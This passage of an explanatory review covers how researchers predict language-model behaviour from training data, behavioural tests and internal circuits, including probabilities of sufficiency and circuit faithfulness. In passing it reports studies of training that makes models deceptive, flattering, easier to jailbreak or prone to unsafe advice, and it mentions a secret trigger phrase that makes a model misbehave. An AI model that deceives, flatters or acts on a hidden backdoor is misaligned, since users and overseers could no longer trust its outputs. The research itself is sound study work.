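| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts were close, the third was far too low and the fourth was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried several multiples and reported the best result, which overstates how well the method would work in real use. GPT-4o detected none of the preferences when given the same data. For the panda data, the forecast took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for training. Running a fifth of the training would have taken about as long as the forecast, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether that would have predicted the result better.

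Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used sparse autoencoders to find concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected responses in training data. This helped them identify that training on a widely used open dataset would make a model easier to jailbreak. Such methods examine what the data contains as much as how the model works, so it is natural to compare them with a capable reader of the data.

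### Reading the data, or running a trial

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasters on more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning would increase a fault such as deception or flattery. Frontier models that read samples of the fine-tuning data scored AUROCs of 0.48–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A model predicting its own response to training scored 0.448. The best forecaster scored 0.801 without using the target model's internals. It combined an AI agent's report on the data with how often each fault had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already showed it.

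The last signal, the model's behaviour before training, is the most relevant to this section's question, but by itself it had an AUROC of 0.410, worse than guessing. The content of the data mattered far more. However, the test used multiple-choice questions to measure faults, and the forecaster's advice on which examples to remove had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

Some datasets' effects on a model are hard to predict by reading the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that Anthropic found business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model less honest. They generated thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects. On 64 of them, machine-learning researchers predicted the effect correctly 63% of the time and a frontier model 86%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

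The alternative is to train and measure. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give bad advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. The two rates followed a simple rule:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. For a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, the predicted position on the other subject is −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1, so it should give unsafe advice there about 54% of the time. For models not used in the fitting, the median R-squared was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery.

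The formula uses only outputs, but it depends on how the developers train the model. β for transfer from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Someone who measured the unsafe medical answers without knowing which layers had changed could badly misjudge the risk on other topics.

A trial also has to be long enough. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples. But with full probabilities, Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the transfer by reusing a few hundred texts many times. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) recommends running a limited trial before acting on an uncertain theory about which data causes a behaviour, and checking other abilities and safety at the same time. Even with these checks, testers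 can miss a trait they don't think to measure.

### History or mechanism?

A model's training history is what its developers trained it on, in what order and from what starting weights. Someone who knows this history can often predict how the model will respond to further training without knowing how the model works. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that learned German and then heard only French, like children adopted abroad. When trained on German again, they learned it faster than models that had never heard it, as someone who knew their history might have expected.

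Swapping layers between the models showed that the advantage depended mainly on the earliest layers. Unlike the history, this small finding about the mechanism also supports the forecast that replacing those layers will remove most of the advantage.

Developers usually know a model's training history, but outside auditors may not. An auditor can then look for traces of it in the internals, as Song and colleagues did. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses the change in a student model's weights to identify the preference it has acquired, without access to the training data. The auditor can also fine-tune the model as a trial and measure only its outputs. Neither method is possible with transcripts alone, but the second doesn't require access to the weights, because some companies sell fine-tuning without releasing them.

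## Can observed behaviour show that a proposed cause is sufficient?

Observed behaviour can show that a cause was sufficient in a particular case, and tests on a random sample can show roughly how often it is sufficient across a wider range of cases. Behaviour can show that the cause is always sufficient only if the range is small enough to test every case. Evidence from inside a model usually has the same limits, because researchers also gather it on a sample of prompts.

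### Three meanings of "sufficient"

A sufficient cause, in the sense most relevant here, is a factor whose presence brings about an effect across a stated range of circumstances. For example, someone might propose that the hint "I think it's A" is enough to make a model answer A on any multiple-choice exam question.

Researchers who study circuits call a circuit sufficient if it still produces a behaviour after they ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses "faithfulness" for how closely a circuit replicates the full model's performance. The ablation test identifies parts of the model, not parts of the prompt, that are enough for the behaviour, so a circuit can pass it on questions that contain no hint.

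In causal discovery, which tries to infer causes from data, "causal sufficiency" is the assumption that researchers have observed every common cause of the variables they measured (*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, 2026). In old transcripts about functions like `randomNum`, an unrecorded common cause might be careless programmers, who choose misleading names and write confusing arithmetic. An algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency would ignore this possibility and link the names directly to the mistakes. Other algorithms, such as FCI, allow for hidden common causes and leave open how the names and mistakes are linked. Researchers who rename the parameters themselves don't need the assumption.

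### Removing a hint and adding one

Necessity and sufficiency are easy to confuse in experiments on prompts. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define a probability for each. Let X be 1 if the proposed cause is present and Y be 1 if the effect occurs. Let Y₁ be what the outcome would be if someone made the cause present, and Y₀ what it would be if someone made it absent. Then:

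Probability of necessity = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Probability of sufficiency = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

The probability of necessity is the chance that, when both the cause and the effect occurred, the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, when neither occurred, adding the cause would have produced the effect.

In an invented example, researchers have 40 exam questions where the hint was included and the model answered A. They also have 100 questions without the hint, where the model gave an answer other than A.

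| Questions | Edit | Answers that change as predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with the hint, answered A | Remove the hint | 36 | Necessity 0.90 |
| 100 without the hint, answered otherwise | Add the hint | 20 | Sufficiency 0.20 |

The two results differ because the 40 questions with hints were all hard, while 80 of the other 100 were easy. Of those 100, adding the hint worked on 16 of the 20 hard questions and only 4 of the 80 easy ones. Researchers who only removed hints would have found that the hint nearly always mattered, and might have expected adding it to work on nearly any question.

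On each of those 36 questions, the hint was enough to produce the answer A, given everything else in the prompt. Putting the hint back would only repeat the original run. To find out whether it works elsewhere, researchers have to add it to prompts that lacked it and that vary in ways that might matter, such as difficulty.

A cause can also be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a prompt contains both the user's opinion and a leaked answer key, and both point to answer A. If either alone is enough to make the model answer A, removing just one doesn't change the answer, and someone who tried only single removals would conclude that neither mattered.

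Renaming the parameters of `randomNum` almost eliminated the mistake, so in that script the names were close to necessary for it. Two of CHIVE's other edits provide some evidence about sufficiency. Deleting the rest of the script didn't reduce the mistakes, so the function alone was enough to produce them. Renaming only `min` removed nearly all of them, so the name `max` was rarely enough by itself. A broader test would put both names, in the same order, into functions that Gemma explains correctly. Even then, the names can't be the whole cause, because reading `max` as the top of the range is a mistake only in functions where it isn't the top.

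CHIVE starts from prompts where the model already shows the behaviour, so most of its edits test whether a proposed cause is necessary. Predictors that do well on its claims may be good at recognising which part of a prompt a behaviour depends on. Their scores are weaker evidence that they could predict where else the same cause would produce the behaviour.

### What success rates leave open

Researchers often know only how frequently an effect occurs with and without the cause. Suppose a model answers A in 60% of runs with a hint and 40% of runs without it. At least two very different situations fit these rates, shown here as numbers of runs out of 100:

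| What the run would give | Hint only attracts | Hint attracts and repels |
|---|---|---|
| A with or without the hint | 40 | 0 |
| A only with the hint | 20 | 60 |
| A only without the hint | 0 | 40 |
| Never A | 40 | 0 |

In both columns, 60 runs give A with the hint and 40 give A without it. Among the 60 runs that wouldn't give A without the hint, adding it would produce A in 20 runs in the first column and in all 60 in the second. The probability of sufficiency is therefore one third in the first column and 1 in the second, so we can't determine it from the rates alone.

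Tian and Pearl work out the range of possible answers. Let p₁ be the rate of the effect with the cause and p₀ the rate without it, both measured in an experiment. The share of cases in which the effect would occur with the cause and not without it, called the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), must satisfy:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

For the hint, this gives a range from 0.2 to 0.6. If the researchers assigned the hint to runs at random, dividing both limits by 1 − p₀ gives a range from one third to 1 for the probability of sufficiency. Tian and Pearl prove that these limits can't be narrowed without further assumptions. Assuming monotonicity, which here means that the hint never turns an A into something else, rules out the second column and fixes the probability of sufficiency at one third. Monotonicity is often plausible, but a model trained to resist flattery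 might violate it by reacting against a user's opinion.

The range is narrow when the effect is large. If we treat the observed rates for `randomNum` as exact (26 in 30 with the original, misleading names and 1 in 30 without them), those names make the difference in 83–87% of runs, and their probability of sufficiency in that script is between 0.86 and 0.90.

In medicine, researchers can usually give only a range for a probability of causation, because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) is about narrowing this range using whatever is known about the causal structure.

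### Running both versions

Researchers can often observe how a language model answers the same question both with and without the hint, whereas doctors can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated. If the program always chooses the most probable next token and the hardware rounds numbers the same way, the same prompt gives the same response every time. Researchers can then compare the two answers for each of 100 questions and count how many questions fall in each row of the table above. For those prompts and that edit, they don't need to assume monotonicity or use Tian and Pearl's limits.

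Researchers still have to define "without the hint". They could delete the sentence, replace it with a neutral remark or make it point to B, and they would be answering a slightly different question in each case.

Random sampling makes the comparison harder. Researchers can replay the same random draws with the edited prompt, but the result may depend on how the program turns a draw into a token. Suppose the answer can only be A or B, and the program draws a number between 0 and 1. One program always assigns A to the lowest numbers, so it outputs A for draws below 0.6 with the hint and below 0.4 without it. Any draw that gives A without the hint also gives A with it, as in the first column of the table.

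Another program assigns the lowest numbers to whichever answer is more probable. With the hint, draws below 0.6 still produce A. Without it, draws below 0.6 produce B and those above produce A, so adding the hint changes the answer on every draw, as in the second column. Both programs produce A at the same rates. Whether a hint "would have changed this answer" therefore depends partly on the sampling program, and a forecast of the rates is usually more useful.

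### Why thirty successes are not enough

Suppose researchers add the hint to 30 randomly chosen questions and the model answers A every time. The hint could still fail fairly often on other questions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule that drug regulators use for this problem. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. For 30 questions without a failure, the upper limit for the hint's failure rate is about 10%. If the hint failed on 10% of questions, 30 successes in a row would still happen about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

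The 30 successes therefore support the statement that the hint works on at least 90% of questions of this kind. Supporting 99.9% would take about 3,000 successes without a failure. The rule also applies to subgroups. If 300 questions produced no failures but only 30 of them were in French, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% overall and about 10% for French questions.

These figures are numbers of contexts, not responses. For each edit, CHIVE collects thirty responses to one prompt, which measure how often the behaviour occurs with that prompt but provide very little evidence about other prompts. If the program always picks the most probable token, all thirty responses are identical.

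The questions also have to be a random sample of those the claim covers. The 10% limit doesn't apply if the researchers chose questions on which they expected the hint to work, or if users send a different mix. A rare exception could also matter far more than its frequency suggests, as with the secret phrase that makes a model misbehave.

One failure refutes the claim that the hint always works. Researchers will then probably narrow the claim, for example to hard questions. But they will have chosen the narrower claim to fit existing results, so they need new questions to test it.

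### Several circuits can pass the same test

Tests of circuits have similar problems, and their results also depend on what researchers substitute for the rest of the model's activity. Take network A, which copies its input x into u and v and returns 0.5u + 0.5v. Suppose someone proposes that the path through u is sufficient. With x = 6, the full network returns 6. If the researcher replaces v with 0, the network returns 3, and if they replace it with an average value of 4, it returns 5. With x = 4, replacing v with the same average gives 4, which matches the full network's output and makes the path through u look sufficient. Miller and colleagues survey such choices and warn that faithfulness scores are not robust to them.

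Even a perfect score may not single out one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every possible circuit. Of these, 85 gave the right answer every time when run without the rest of the network.

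They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that each unit in a circuit might be computing. On average, 535.8 different interpretations fitted each circuit. One might be "either input is on, but not both", and another "the first is on and the second is off, or the reverse". They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network whose responses to edits matched either one. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

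The median number of interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in models that perform many tasks. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone still contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test. It is unclear how far these results extend to language models, because nobody can list all the circuits in one.

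Having several valid explanations isn't always a problem. Méloux and colleagues note that one could ask only that an explanation predict behaviour and help to control it. Two circuits that predict the same result for every planned intervention are equally good for forecasting. If their predictions differ for one of those interventions, testing it can help to decide between them.

### Two subcircuits compared

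A series of posts called "Which Circuit is it?" tries to choose between two such candidates, numbered 34 and 44, in another small network that computes XOR. Its fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, runs the network on an original input and a changed one. If the subcircuit is sufficient, copying its activations from the original run into the changed run should restore the original answer. If it is necessary, copying them the other way should make the original answer disappear. Two further tests copy the activations of everything outside the subcircuit instead, to check whether the rest of the network can restore the answer without the subcircuit and whether disturbing the rest spoils the answer.

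The table includes the series' earlier tests, which compared each subcircuit with the full network.

| Test | Did it separate 34 from 44? |
|---|---|
| The four standard inputs | No, both were always right |
| Noisy or rescaled inputs | Not clearly |
| Editing a unit inside the subcircuit, normal values | Slightly, in favour of 34 |
| Editing a unit inside, extreme values | No, most subcircuits passed |
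| Editing a unit outside, normal values | No, both passed |
| Editing a unit outside, extreme values | No, both failed |
| Moving the subcircuit's activations | No, several subcircuits scored perfectly |
| Moving the activations of everything else | Yes, 34 scored highest |

Inputs and outputs alone couldn't distinguish the subcircuits, and neither could most of the internal edits, including the tests of sufficiency and necessity. Checking how much the rest of the network contributed did distinguish them, but versions of subcircuit 34 with the same units and different connections still all scored the same.

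This is one toy network, and the results depended on how it was trained. In a network trained without noise, one subcircuit performed better on noisy inputs and another on unfamiliar ones. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat a perfect sufficiency score as proof that someone has found *the* circuit.

### Models that agree on answers but not on causes

Auditors who can't see inside a company's model might study an open model instead. This would be reasonable if models that give the same answers did so for the same reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

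Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they measured how strongly a model favoured one answer over the other, in log-odds. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. Suppose two models both favour "yes" by 2. Deleting a certain sentence lowers the first model's log-odds by 3, which changes its answer to "no", but doesn't affect the second model. Someone who had studied only the first model would wrongly predict how the second responds, even though the two agreed on the original question.

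Chlenski and colleagues compared each pair of models by squared correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement up to a change of scale. The median was 0.718 for the models' preferences between the answers, 0.451 for the effects of deleting a sentence, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Repeated measurements of the sentence effects agreed at 0.913 or better, so noise explains little of the disagreement.

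The figure for answers is higher partly because the models could identify the right answer. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the medians were much closer, at 0.498 for preferences and 0.428 for deletions. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the questions that both models got right, the order reversed, with medians of 0.214 for preferences and 0.559 for deletions. The abstract on the conference page for *Surrogate Fidelity* omits this qualification and states that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour. The safer conclusion is that two models' agreement on answers doesn't establish that the same parts of the prompt caused those answers.

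An open model can still help predict, in some cases, which sentence in a prompt most affects a closed model's answer. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the sentence that most affected Qwen's answer also most affected GPT-4o's 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence by a simple measure of shared words gave 63%. On the remaining prompts, the two models matched only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the prompts where it predicted GPT-4o well.

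Deleting a sentence mainly tests whether it is necessary. If a passage states the answer twice, deleting either statement may barely change the model's output, although either one alone would be enough. Researchers could test sufficiency by adding the sentence to passages that lack it. Chlenski and colleagues also warn that deletions can produce unusual prompts with side effects of their own.

They also looked inside the open models. Attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a new one, was very similar across models (median squared correlation 0.904), but one model's attention barely predicted which deletions would affect another model (0.002). The size of the change that a deletion caused in the final activations was also similar across models (0.843), but its direction relative to the two answers, which helps determine which answer the model gives, was not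 (0.201). The attention result shows that two models can have similar attention and still respond differently to the same deletion, though it doesn't show how well attention predicts the effects of deletions within one model. Measuring the response directly required only the probabilities of the answers.

### What internal evidence has to establish

A concept that researchers can read in a model's activations may have no effect on the answer, as with the word *Texas* at Gemma's answer position. Editing the activations may change the behaviour, but Joshi and colleagues point out that calling them the mechanism also implies that the behaviour depends on them and that nothing else in the model would produce the same behaviour.

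Joshi and colleagues add that a claim of necessity has to specify what stays fixed. In GPT-2 small, the name movers are hardly necessary if the heads that compensate for their loss can respond. If researchers froze those heads at their original values, the correct name's lead would fall further and the name movers would look much more important. To predict the effect of an ordinary ablation, researchers need the result without freezing, because the other heads will be free to respond.

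Researchers often describe such results in stronger terms than their methods support. In a pilot study of 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues used Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) to compare the evidence each method can provide with the claim its wording implies. For example, training a probe provides an association, but writing that the model "encodes" a concept suggests a counterfactual claim. In 53.5% of 185 claims, the wording implied a higher level than the method reached. The share was no larger in abstracts than elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement.

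The figure falls to 47.0% if one treats conventional phrases such as "the circuit" as mere names. Language models did the classifying and people checked a sample, but the models agreed only moderately with one another about what the wording implied. Joshi and colleagues also stress that the study measures wording and doesn't show that the findings are wrong. The result is still a reason to look at what an experiment did before using its conclusion in a forecast.

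With the weights of network A, we can prove that it returns x for every x, which no finite list of inputs and outputs could establish. But researchers usually test a language model's circuits on a sample of prompts instead of proving anything about all prompts. If a circuit works on 30 randomly chosen prompts, it could still fail on about 10% of the rest.
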